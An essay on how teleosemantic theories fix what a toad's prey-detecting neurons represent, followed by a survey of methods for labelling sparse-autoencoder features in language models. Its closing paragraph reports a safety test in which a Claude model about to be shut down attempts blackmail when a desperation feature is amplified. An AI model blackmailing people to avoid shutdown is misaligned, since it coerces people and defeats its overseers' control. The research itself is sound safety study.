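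Artiga objects that combining the candidates avoids indeterminacy only by assigning implausible contents. A dragonfly's neurons would represent a black, small, nutritious, non-poisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito, which no scientist says they do. He borrows Neander's example of a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday, which would have no indeterminacy problem but would be terrible. A theory must assign contents that are both determinate and reasonably close to those that science and common sense ascribe.

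Artiga concedes that the long list is not as bizarre as "today is Tuesday", and "small, dark, moving food" is not bizarre at all. But Agar's reason for including nutrition applies equally to freedom from disease, since infected flies benefited ancestral frogs less. To keep the content short, Agar needs a further principle for deciding which causes of selection belong in it.

### Two contents for two explanations

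Collier gets two contents by changing what it means to carry information. On Neander's definition, an event carries information about its causes. On Collier's, the firing carries information about a property F whenever it changes the probability that F is present:

P(F | firing) ≠ P(F)

This does not require F to cause the firing. A barometer's needle carries information about a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both the storm and the needle's movement. In the earlier example with invented numbers, firing raises the probability of the worm configuration from 0.5 to 1 and that of food from 0.5 to 0.9. Information is usually measured as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, so a burst of firing carries 1 bit about shape and roughly 0.85 bits about food.

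On Collier's theory, the firing represents whatever natural selection favoured it for carrying information about. He argues that this includes prey as well as the worm configuration, because the toad tracks prey by tracking the configuration. The information about prey need not be perfect. If a meal adds four times as much fitness as a snap takes away, snapping increases fitness on average whenever more than a quarter of the snaps catch prey. Building and running a more accurate detector may reduce fitness by more than the extra accuracy adds.

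Collier argues that this theory yields two contents, not the single content "worm-configured or prey". In Collier's imaginary environment, all prey is brown and nothing else is. Some toads there have neurons that respond to the worm configuration, and others have neurons that respond to brown. Both kinds catch the same amount of prey, so if one kind outcompetes the other, it is because its detector needs fewer resources. Tracking prey and tracking a particular visible property therefore contribute separately to fitness. This is a good argument for two functions, but it establishes two contents only if each function fixes a content, which Neander would deny.

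Mark Rowlands had proposed a similar division in 1997, but he assigned one content to the visual circuit, whose function is to detect a shape, and the other to the whole toad, which uses the circuit to detect prey. Collier sees no reason why one state should not have both contents, and compares such a state to the word "some". A host who says that some of the guests came means that at least one came, and implies that not all did. The comparison is weak, because the host can cancel the implication by adding "in fact, they all came", and listeners work it out from what else the host might have said. Nothing in the toad corresponds to the cancellation or to the listeners' reasoning. Rowlands's division does not depend on the comparison, since a circuit and an animal can plainly have different tasks.

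Human vision raises a harder objection. Our ancestors may have evolved cells that respond to red because red helped them find ripe fruit or read emotions in one another's skin. Collier's theory seems to imply that these cells represent ripe fruit as well as red, which he admits is hard to accept. He answers that the toad's T5.2 neurons signal the motor system directly and serve only hunting, whereas people use the perception of red for many purposes. The cells may also have lost their original function, just as feathers first evolved for insulation and now serve flight.

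This reply makes the human case less of a problem for Collier's theory, but it appeals to how the animal uses the signal, which is not part of the definition of information. If use decides whether a state has a second content, Collier's theory is closer to Millikan's than it looks.

The theory also has trouble limiting the detector's contents to two. In the version of the example where one edible thing in ten carries a disease, the detector's firing raises the probability of healthy food from 0.45 to 0.81. Collier distinguishes "prey" from idle alternatives, such as "worm-configured or a four-sided triangle", on the grounds that biologists have an explanatory use for "prey". But a biologist who studies parasites in toads has a use for "healthy prey". If that is enough to add a third content, the number of contents depends on biologists' interests, and the theory faces the objection that Artiga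 raised against Goode and Griffiths.

### Shea's condition on input

Nicholas Shea used correlation for a more limited purpose in "Consumers Need Information" (2007). On a theory like Millikan's, the firing represents whatever has to be true for the snap to succeed. Shea objected that content defined this way does little to explain success. If "food" is simply the condition under which snapping feeds the toad, then saying that the toad got fed because it correctly represented food means little more than that the conditions for getting fed were met. He proposed that the state must also carry information about what it represents, in the sense of correlating with it.

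Collier imagines toads that live where prey is always within reach and that flick out their tongues at random. Their flicks succeed because prey is there, but whatever triggers a flick carries no information about prey, since the probability of prey is 1 with or without the trigger. So on Shea's condition, the trigger does not represent prey.

Real toads pass this test for both food and shape, so we can't use Shea's condition to decide between the two. Withrington points out that the kimu also meets the condition for the absence of snorf, because its brain state correlated with snorf-free places. In later work, Shea counts being nutritious among the properties that frogs represent in their prey.

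That later work is more pluralist. According to *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Shea starts from particular successes in cognitive science and asks which theory of content best accounts for each. Applied to the toad, this approach would allow different contents in different explanations. But one would still have to show that an explanation of hunting has to treat the toad as representing food, which Neander disputes.

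### Representing the kind of animal that has both properties

Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, tries to explain why the choice between shape and food is so hard before proposing a way around it. His example is an imaginary creature that eats orange, round things, most of which are peaches, but the toad's invented numbers illustrate the point equally well. If the firing means "worm-configured thing", it is always correct, and a correct firing brings 0.9 meals on average. If it means "food", it is correct 90 per cent of the time, and a correct firing brings one meal. Mistaken firings bring nothing, so:

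1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 meals per firing

The closer the content is to the property that triggers the detector, the more often the toad is correct, but the less it benefits on average each time it is correct. Natural selection depends only on how often the toad is correct multiplied by that average benefit, and this product is the same for both contents.

Martínez concludes that it is a mistake to pick one property from the range. He looks instead at why the properties occurred together for long enough for a detector to evolve. Here he draws on Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, on which a kind can be a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. His procedure has three steps:

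1. List the properties that the detector has the function of indicating. For the peach-eater, these include being orange, being round and being nutritious.
2. Find the mechanism that keeps those properties together, which is presumably the reproduction of peaches.
3. Take as the content the whole cluster of properties that this mechanism keeps together, which is the kind *peach*.

If several mechanisms qualify, Martínez chooses the one that maintains the smallest cluster. Without this rule, the creature's state might represent the whole planet if the Earth were one huge self-regulating system.

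The result is a single content that differs from Agar's combined one. A peach that stays green is still a peach, so the content "peach" would be correct of it, while "orange, round, nutritious thing" would not. With either content, the creature is mistaken about a cardboard orange.

Artiga adopts the idea of looking at how the properties are related, but he objects that the procedure does not exclude the patterns of light on the retina, which also occur regularly with the prey. He also objects that some properties animals seem to represent, such as redness, may not belong to a cluster of this kind. He therefore begins with Millikan's method, which rules out the light. He then considers the properties that explain the catcher's past successes and selects the one that best explains why the others occur together.

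He applies this to a group of neurons that guide dragonflies towards prey. These neurons fire only when a target about 1 to 2 degrees across moves through their receptive field in a particular direction. The dragonfly then turns onto a course that ends in a catch about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose first that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why the target is small, can fly and is nutritious, but being small does not explain why it is nutritious, and being nutritious does not explain why it can fly. The neurons therefore represent a mosquito.

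However, dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and an explanation based on being a mosquito does not apply to aphids. Artiga accepts that the content is therefore something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper or...", which "bug" roughly translates.

The toad case is much the same. If toads ate only one species of earthworm, being an earthworm of that species would explain both the long, crawling body and the nourishment, and the content would be that species on both theories. But toads also eat crickets and millipedes. On Artiga's theory, the content would then be a long list of animals, roughly equivalent to "prey". Martínez's theory faces more difficulty, because earthworms and crickets do not share a mechanism of reproduction, and any mechanism general enough to cover both would also cover many animals that toads do not hunt.

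We can also ask why a relation between the prey's properties should fix what the toad represents. Artiga answers that content should help us make sense of behaviour. For example, when a hive is too hot, honeybees gather a transparent liquid and spread it around the hive, which cools as the liquid evaporates. Saying that the bees represent water connects these facts, because being water explains why the liquid is transparent and why it cools the hive.

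The answer is attractive for bees, but it has an odd consequence for toads. Two populations of toads could have the same visual circuit and hunt in the same way, even if one had always lived on a single species of worm and the other on fifty species of small animal. On Artiga's theory, the circuit's firing would have different contents in the two populations. This does not refute the theory, since teleosemanticists already accept that history matters to content. But it means the extra precision comes from facts about the prey and would not help anyone predict what either population will snap at.

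### Withrington's causal route to prey

Withrington also concludes that the content is "prey", by combining a requirement from Millikan with one from Neander. On his causal-behavioural theory, the content must be something the animal needed for its behaviour to succeed and also a normal cause of the state. If several candidates meet both requirements, the content is the one most important to the benefit that explains selection.

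Withrington sets out the frog's functions as a hierarchy. The frog catches nutritious objects by catching flies, catches flies by catching small moving objects, and catches small moving objects by snapping in response to small moving images on its retina. The content is the first item, going down from the top, that causes the detector to fire. Nutrition does not cause the firing, because a frog can starve among plentiful food that does not move. Flies come next, and Withrington counts them as a cause because a living fly's body and behaviour produce the small moving object that the frog sees. The frog therefore represents a fly, or prey if we drop the simplification about its diet.

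The theory depends on "fly" passing the causal test that "nutritious" fails. Neander would exclude both, because the neurons would fire at anything with the right size and movement. Withrington replies that the explanation of the firing also includes what made the object move, which was something alive on the occasions that mattered for selection.

This reply probably does not lead to "prey". The distasteful red earthworm crawls using its own muscles, as an ordinary earthworm does, and triggers the toad's neurons in the same way. Both worms move because they are live animals of a certain build, whether or not toads benefit from eating them. Tracing the moving shape to its causes therefore seems to lead to "small crawling animal", which correctly describes the red worm. Including deeper causes might even make nutrition part of the content again, because the muscle that moves a worm also helps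 nourish the toad. Peter Schulte had noted a similar problem for Neander in 2018, arguing that once the hidden causes of visible features count, her theory may allow deeper properties than she wants.

Withrington allows that researchers may ascribe a content besides "prey", such as "small moving thing", when they explain how the visual system processes its input. His position here is close to Collier's, except that he requires causes, while Collier accepts correlations.

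Withrington also reports Millikan's tentative alternative, that the firing represents only an opportunity to catch and swallow something. Her reason is that nothing in the frog uses information about what the moving object is. Taken literally, this would make the firing correct for a piece of cardboard small enough to swallow. He doubts that she means this, and if the opportunity has to be a nourishing one, the content includes food again.

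### Accepting the indeterminacy

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that the search for a single content may be a mistake. His position, which he calls indeterminacy realism, is that some simple states really have indeterminate content, and that a theory that implies this describes them correctly.

Bergman begins by separating harmless indeterminacy from the destructive kind. Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, had argued that a speaker's past use of a word is compatible with any future use, which would leave the word with no meaning. Vagueness is much milder. There may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but "bald" clearly does not apply to a man with a full head of hair, or to an electron. Bergman thinks the frog's state may likewise be indeterminate between "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing",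 but that it does not mean "pellet" or "distant helicopter". A talking frog that heard a sentence with the same indeterminacy could still use it to decide where to aim.

The comparison shows that a state can be useful without having a fully determinate content. Bergman acknowledges that it is not close in every respect. Hair can thin by degrees, whereas shape and being food are different properties, and an object can have either without the other. Bergman (2024) later concluded in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* that vagueness is probably a different kind of phenomenon.

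Bergman's positive argument, which develops one by David Papineau, starts from the fact that philosophers disagree both about which theory of content is right and about which answer a right theory should give for the frog. Some think content should make sense of what the animal does, which favours food. Others think it should match what the animal can tell apart, which favours the moving shape. These intuitions conflict, so they cannot settle the matter. Bergman proposes that the best explanation of this deadlock is that there is no single right answer.

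Disagreement alone is weak evidence for this, since philosophers disagree about many questions that may well have answers. But Bergman can also identify what each side is tracking. The detector normally fires in response to a shape, and snapping normally helps the toad because it catches food. Neander and Millikan can accept both facts and still disagree about which one to call "content", so it is plausible that some of their dispute is about the word.

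But if this is the explanation, it supports the view that the state has two contents at least as well as the view that there is no fact of the matter. Bergman recognises this and suggests that an indeterminate state has several contents, each with a somewhat different explanatory role. He later defines a theory as indeterminate if some representation meets the theory's conditions for having at least two different contents. Collier's theory is indeterminate by that definition, although Collier denies that it is, so they disagree here mainly about what to call the same result.

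Bergman describes the resulting standards as a "mosaic" of norms. A firing can resemble ancestral toads' successes in one respect, because a worm-configured thing is there, but not in another, because the thing is not food. Correctness therefore comes in degrees and depends on which respect is considered. Since people usually think of truth as all or nothing, Bergman suggests that correctness and truth may differ for states like these. He also points out that the candidate contents have to be compatible. "There is an insect" and "there is a speck" can both help explain one snap, but "there is an insect" and "there is no insect" could not.

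### What could tell the claims apart

Watching when toads snap will not show whether the detector's firing has two contents, one combined content or no determinate content, because all three claims fit the same behaviour. Evidence about how the firing works inside the toad would be more useful.

A combined content would be more plausible if the neurons fired strongly only when the shape came with some sign of food, such as a smell. Toads readily hunt cardboard, which counts against this. Two contents would have better support if two mechanisms used the firing for different purposes. Suppose one mechanism used it to line up the snap with the object's long axis, and another used it to prepare the stomach for a meal. The first would depend on the object's shape and the second on its being food, and damage to one could leave the other intact. According to Collier, however, the toad uses these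 neurons' information only for catching prey. Because the firing has one use and one evolutionary history, nothing in the toad clearly distinguishes a state with two contents from a state whose content is indeterminate.

How an animal responds to its own mistakes is also evidence of what it represents. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, proposes that a state represents whatever it tends to track better as the animal learns from failed predictions. If a toad bit cardboard several times and then began to look for other signs that a strip was edible, that would be evidence that its detector represents food. Toads seem poor at this kind of learning, since Ewert found them hard to condition.

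Toads are not wholly inflexible, though. When they learned to hunt the hand that fed them, their response became a better guide to where food comes from and a worse guide to the worm configuration, so Buckner's standard favours "food". He would probably give this little weight, because he intends his theory for animals that learn more flexibly and thinks modest, appearance-like contents look more promising for animals like frogs.

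A failed snap does not always mean that the animal misrepresented its target. *Mental Misrepresentation in Non-human Psychopathology* gives the example of a frog that correctly represents an insect, but a bird eats the insect before the frog's tongue arrives. A frog that treated this as a perceptual mistake would learn the wrong lesson. To use learning as a test, experimenters would have to show that the animal changes how it classifies the object, and does not just become less willing to snap.

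Whether the toad's detector has two contents or no determinate content seems to be a question for argument, not experiment. It depends on whether any explanation needs a single verdict on each snap. In the numerical example, the healthy toad is right about shape in all 100 snaps and about food in 90. A neuroscientist studying how well the visual circuit works needs the shape figure, and an ecologist studying how well the toad feeds needs the food figure. It is hard to think of anyone who needs a third figure for how often the toad is right overall. Unless someone does, it is more informative to say that the toad's snaps have two standards of correctness than to say that nothing settles which standard applies.

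### Does the indeterminacy spread to human belief?

Price warned that if a theory allows indeterminate content in frogs, it will be hard to avoid the same result for people. Bergman replies that people use their beliefs in inferences, and that even a simple teleosemantic theory gives determinate contents to states used in this way.

Inference could help to distinguish the two contents. Suppose a woman sees a cardboard strip jerking across a path on a string. She believes that it is moving like a worm and that it is not food. If the first belief meant "food", she would be contradicting herself, and it would make no sense for her to look round for whoever is holding the string. She has separate states for configuration and for food, draws different conclusions from them and can give up one while keeping the other. The two states therefore help her under different conditions, and a theory based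 on those conditions can give them different contents. The toad has no such separate states, since it cannot register that a thing is worm-configured but inedible.

So Bergman is right that the toad's particular indeterminacy need not arise for a person who thinks about shape and food separately. But inference distinguishes contents only if the person uses them differently. W. V. Quine argued that we could reinterpret a speaker's word for "rabbit" as "undetached part of a rabbit" and adjust the rest of the language to match, so that every inference would be as good as before. Teleosemanticists can reply that this is a problem for every theory of meaning.

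Christopher Peacocke raised a problem in 1992 that is more specific to theories based on benefit. The belief that all earthworms are edible serves its owner just as well if the only edible earthworms are those that will ever affect her. The problem is to explain why the belief concerns all earthworms and not just those. She might infer that an earthworm on some remote island is edible, but if the worm never affects her, neither does the truth of that conclusion. One possible answer is that she uses the concept "all" in thousands of other beliefs, and its function comes from its general contribution to them. This is reasonable, but it relies on an account of how concepts combine, which goes well beyond the simple theory that yields indeterminacy in the toad.

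Artiga worries that a theory that accepts indeterminacy in dragonflies will also have to accept it in many of the unconscious states that cognitive scientists ascribe to people. Bergman's appeal to inference does not obviously protect these states from indeterminacy. For example, a cell early in the visual system that responds to edges does not take part in reasoning as a belief does. If its content is determinate, that must be because of how later stages of vision use its signal. A defender of indeterminacy would have to show, for each such state, that its use favours one content over the others.

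## How do researchers decide what a feature in a neural network represents?

Artificial neural networks also contain internal states that respond to some things and influence others, and researchers have to decide what to call these states. Most of this work now concerns language models. A language model receives text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a sentence, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of text.

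Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a language model turns input words into output words using long lists of numbers called activations. The model computes them in a series of layers. Each token has a running list, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A neuron is a unit that produces one of the numbers inside a layer.

Researchers first tried to name single neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A feature can therefore also be a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the list of numbers that records the neurons' activity. If the list had only three numbers, one direction might be "the first and third rise together while the second stays the same". The feature is active to the extent that the current list contains that pattern.

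### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A model may use more directions than its list has numbers, because a long list has room for a great many directions that barely overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe its two parts. The encoder takes a list of activations x and computes how active each feature is. The decoder then tries to rebuild the list by adding up the features' directions:

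x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, which is never negative, dᵢ is its direction, and b is a constant. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The autoencoder may therefore rebuild the list for one token as 6 times one direction plus 2 times another, with nearly all the other features at zero.

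Templeton and her colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, but in each one fewer than 300 were active on a token on average. One feature in the largest autoencoder responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

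The rebuilt lists accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, so up to 35 per cent may have been missing. In the largest autoencoder, 65 per cent of the features were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The autoencoder supplies only directions and amounts of activity, so researchers still have to work out what each feature represents.

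### Naming a feature by what activates it

The usual way to name a feature starts from the texts that activate it:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and record how active the feature is at each token.
2. Pick out the passages that activate it most, often with some that activate it less.
3. Show these passages, with the activating tokens marked, to a person or to another language model, which writes a short description.
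4. Give the description, without the recorded activations, to a model that predicts how active the feature will be on a set of passages.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

In 2023, OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model, using its GPT-4 model to write and score the descriptions. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly.

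Scores of this kind are usually correlations. Suppose a feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, to other landmarks, and two candidate descriptions lead to the following predictions on a scale from 0 to 10. All the numbers are invented.

| Passage | Actual activation | Predicted from "bridges" | Predicted from "the Golden Gate Bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge at sunset | 10 | 9 | 10 |
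| The fort beside the Golden Gate | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| A bridge over the Thames | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| The Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A recipe for soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation with the actual activations is 0.63 for "bridges" and 0.99 for "the Golden Gate Bridge". Without the Thames passage, both descriptions would score above 0.9, so the score depends on whether the test includes near misses.

A high score in the 2023 work was weak evidence that a description was accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the descriptions and found them far from faithful, even for the 0.6 per cent of neurons that GPT-4 itself had scored as well explained.

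Researchers still use the same basic method, with better models and different tests. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, sorts documents into bands by how strongly they activate a feature and adds a band of documents that do not activate it. A Gemini model receives snippets from each band and writes a description of at most 20 words. It then uses the description to predict which band other documents came from. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual ranks.

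*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a simpler test, in which a model reads the description and tries to pick out four activating passages from a set of eight. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in scores on such tests, so two scores are hard to compare unless they come from the same procedure.

OpenAI pointed out in 2023 that its method described neurons only in terms of the input. Its example was a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. The same texts would activate it in either case, so the method would give it the same description.

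### Naming a feature by what it does to the output

To find out what a feature does, researchers can steer the model by setting the feature's activation artificially high, or ablate the feature by setting its activation to zero. They then compare the model's predictions with and without the intervention.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into two automatic methods for describing features. The first, TokenChange, runs 32 short random prompts through the model, once normally and once with the feature's activation fixed at a high value. It lists the tokens whose scores change most on average, and a language model then describes what those tokens have in common.

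The second method, VocabProj, needs no text at all. The last step of a language model multiplies a list of activations by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score. VocabProj applies this step directly to the feature's direction d:

token scores = W · LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is the model's standard rescaling of a list before this step. The highest scores belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. Researchers call this shortcut the logit lens. It takes little compute, but it ignores what later layers do with the feature. TokenChange runs the whole model, so it includes these indirect effects.

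The inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes can suggest different descriptions of it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes a feature in Google's Gemma-2 2B that activates most on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes tokens including "week", "day" and "year". A description based on its inputs would be "events", and one based on its outputs would be "units of time". Together they suggest the feature helps the model continue "election" with "year" or "inauguration" with "day".

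An output description covers what a feature does, but not why that is useful. Ewert showed with an electrode that activity in the toad's tectum can set off a snap, but snapping benefited toads because food was usually there. Similarly, promoting "year" helps a language model in training if "year" is often the next word in the text.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that after the word "election", the feature raises the probability of "year" from 0.05 to 0.30 and lowers the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion. Training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. When "year" comes next, the feature reduces the penalty by ln(0.30/0.05), or about 1.79. When another token comes next, it increases the penalty by ln(0.95/0.70), or about 0.31. The feature therefore reduces the average penalty only if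 "year" follows "election" more than about 15 per cent of the time, although its effect on the output is the same however often "year" follows.

### Testing the two kinds of description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions from activating texts with descriptions from the two output methods. They sampled features from autoencoders trained on Gemma-2 2B (4,160 features), Llama-3.1 8B (2,560) and GPT-2 small (2,880), along with 2,560 ordinary neurons from the version of Llama-3.1 8B that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Each description then went through two tests:

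- **Input test.** A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average.
- **Output test.** The researchers amplify the feature while the model continues three open-ended prompts, at four strengths each, which gives 12 texts. They do the same for two random features. A judge model reads the description and picks the set of texts that matches it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

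For autoencoder features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the descriptions passed as follows:

| Evidence behind the description | Input test passed | Output test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| VocabProj | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three together | 66.6% | 64.9% |

Descriptions from activating texts did better on the input test, descriptions from output methods did better on the output test, and descriptions based on all three kinds of evidence did best on both. The contrast was sharper for the neurons. Descriptions from activating texts passed the input test for 85.6 per cent of the neurons but the output test for only 36.9 per cent, hardly better than guessing, while descriptions from VocabProj passed the output test for 45.8 per cent. For the features in Llama's residual stream, however, descriptions from activating texts passed 71.8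 per cent of the output tests, which matched TokenChange and beat VocabProj by more than seven points.

The tests behind these percentages are imperfect. The input test is lenient because the first five sentences need only activate the feature slightly more than the others. A description may fail the output test because it is wrong or because the amplified text is too garbled to recognise, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this test as fairly noisy.

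They also took 100 Gemma features whose two descriptions had passed both tests and read the descriptions side by side. The descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For example, information about bird species triggered one feature, which promoted words related to birdwatching. For another 23 per cent, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, like the events and units of time. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation.

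Output descriptions can also help researchers find a feature's triggers. The team took 1,850 Gemma features listed as dead on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each feature promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the dead features in the residual stream but only 9 per cent of those in another part of the model. Most of the successful prompts were a single vocabulary token after the marker that opens a text. Many of these features had seemed dead only because the original collection of text did not contain the right trigger.

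### Features that read and features that write

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) asked whether some features mainly respond to the input while others mainly affect the output. For each feature, they started with the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and gave the feature two scores.

The input score is the fraction of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are also among those 20. If 41 of 50 activating tokens are on the list, the score is 0.82. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens then ranks highest among the model's predictions. They calculate

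P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is that token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without. If amplification raises the token from a probability near zero to 0.8 and to first place, the output score is about 0.8.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, 6,800 in all. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Both scores were low in the layers between, and few features overall scored high on both.

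For example, a feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers amplified it moderately, the model was not steered towards "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers amplified it by the right amount, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

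The names of the scores can mislead, because the scores measure how closely a feature's triggers and effects match one particular list of tokens, not how easily either could be described. The "primary" feature clearly affects the output, but through a word that usually follows "primary" and is not on the feature's list of 20. The "hair" feature's input score of 0 means only that the tokens that activate it are not themselves words for hair. A feature that always responded to combs and always promoted "hair" would also have an input score of 0.

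The output score was still useful for choosing which features to steer with. Without selection, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. When the researchers kept only features with an output score above 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is partly circular, since the score and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 tokens.

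AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, offers a more independent test because a judge model rates whether the text includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, gains of 86 and 21 per cent. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to AxBench's original results for autoencoders. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 in both layers.

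Later studies also find that activation is a poor guide to steering, but their results for the output score are mixed. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several methods and tasks, that picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour does not give the best steering. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested feature selection on AxBench with the smaller Gemma-2 2B. Their method, which uses descriptions of both a feature's triggers and its effects, did 23.2 per cent better than no selection and 30.5 per cent better than selection by output score, which implies that selection by output score did slightly worse there than no selection.

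### Describing the link between trigger and effect

Liu and colleagues give each feature three descriptions, which cover what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected (the "functional" description). An AI agent writes the descriptions, then tests and revises them for up to ten rounds.

To test the input description, they have a language model write some prompts that should activate the feature and some near misses, which are close in meaning but should not activate it. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets. A description that is right for 90 per cent of the first set but only 60 per cent of the near misses scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72. An overly broad description therefore cannot score well just by covering everything that activates the feature.

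The team compared triggers and effects for 215 Gemma features whose input and output descriptions had both passed their tests:

| Relation between trigger and effect | Share of features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials → "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | tourism → "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" → British forms such as "whilst" |

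The input and output descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent of these features. Among Gur-Arieh's 100 features, 59 per cent of the pairs were not similar. Both studies found that differences are common, which matters more than the exact percentages because the studies used different categories and samples, and the later one used a language model to help sort the pairs.

A functional description of a feature, such as "tourism cues promote the names of destinations", connects a trigger with an effect on the model's output. It leaves out how often such names follow those cues in the training text, and therefore whether promoting them lowers the model's average error.

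### What laboratories do in 2026

Most labelling tools now use some evidence about both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the model's output. Anthropic's standard procedure, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May, is to look at the passages that most strongly activate a feature and the tokens it most directly promotes. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, which tries to replicate Anthropic's labelling method, shows a language model the 24 tokens around the point of strongest activation and the ten tokens the feature promotes most. Neuronpedia calls this its "Say _" method, and a label of that form names a feature after the word it makes the model say. *Automating interpretability with agents* points out, however, that the labelling tool Delphi does not examine promoted tokens and can therefore miss features that are easier to explain by their effects.

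Other laboratories also publish features or neurons with automatic labels. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for its Gemma 3 models, and in January Neuronpedia was adding labels for it. Neuronpedia labels positive and negative activations separately for a small code-writing model from OpenAI, because both carry meaning in that model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers autoencoders for developing as well as studying the Chinese Qwen models. By November, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* was reporting 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community.

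Anthropic's May report gives an example where even evidence from both a feature's inputs and its outputs was not enough to decide what it represents. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, and it answered "Green". Two active features both responded to passages about green and promoted words for green. When the researchers inhibited one, the answer changed to "Red", but inhibiting the other made no difference.

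To find out why, the researchers looked at which later features each one influences. The feature that made no difference influenced features for writing colours as computer codes. When they instead asked the model for green's code, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code for blue. The other feature influenced features for naming colours, including one that promoted the word "green". The tokens a feature promotes directly therefore gave an incomplete picture of its effects, because much of its influence passes through other features.

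The researchers then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Evidence given to Claude | Average normalised rank of the right feature |
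|---|---|
| Activating passages | 0.457 |
| Activating passages and directly promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did barely better than chance with activating passages alone, and the directly promoted tokens added little. Later features helped more, though Claude was still often wrong. The groups consisted of features that the usual evidence does not distinguish, so scores would probably be higher for features picked at random. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

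The distinction can matter for safety. In the same report, the researchers studied several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test where an AI assistant about to be shut down has the chance to blackmail someone. Only one of the features made the model attempt blackmail when amplified. It was connected to later features for acting on desperation, whereas the others were connected to features for discussing it.

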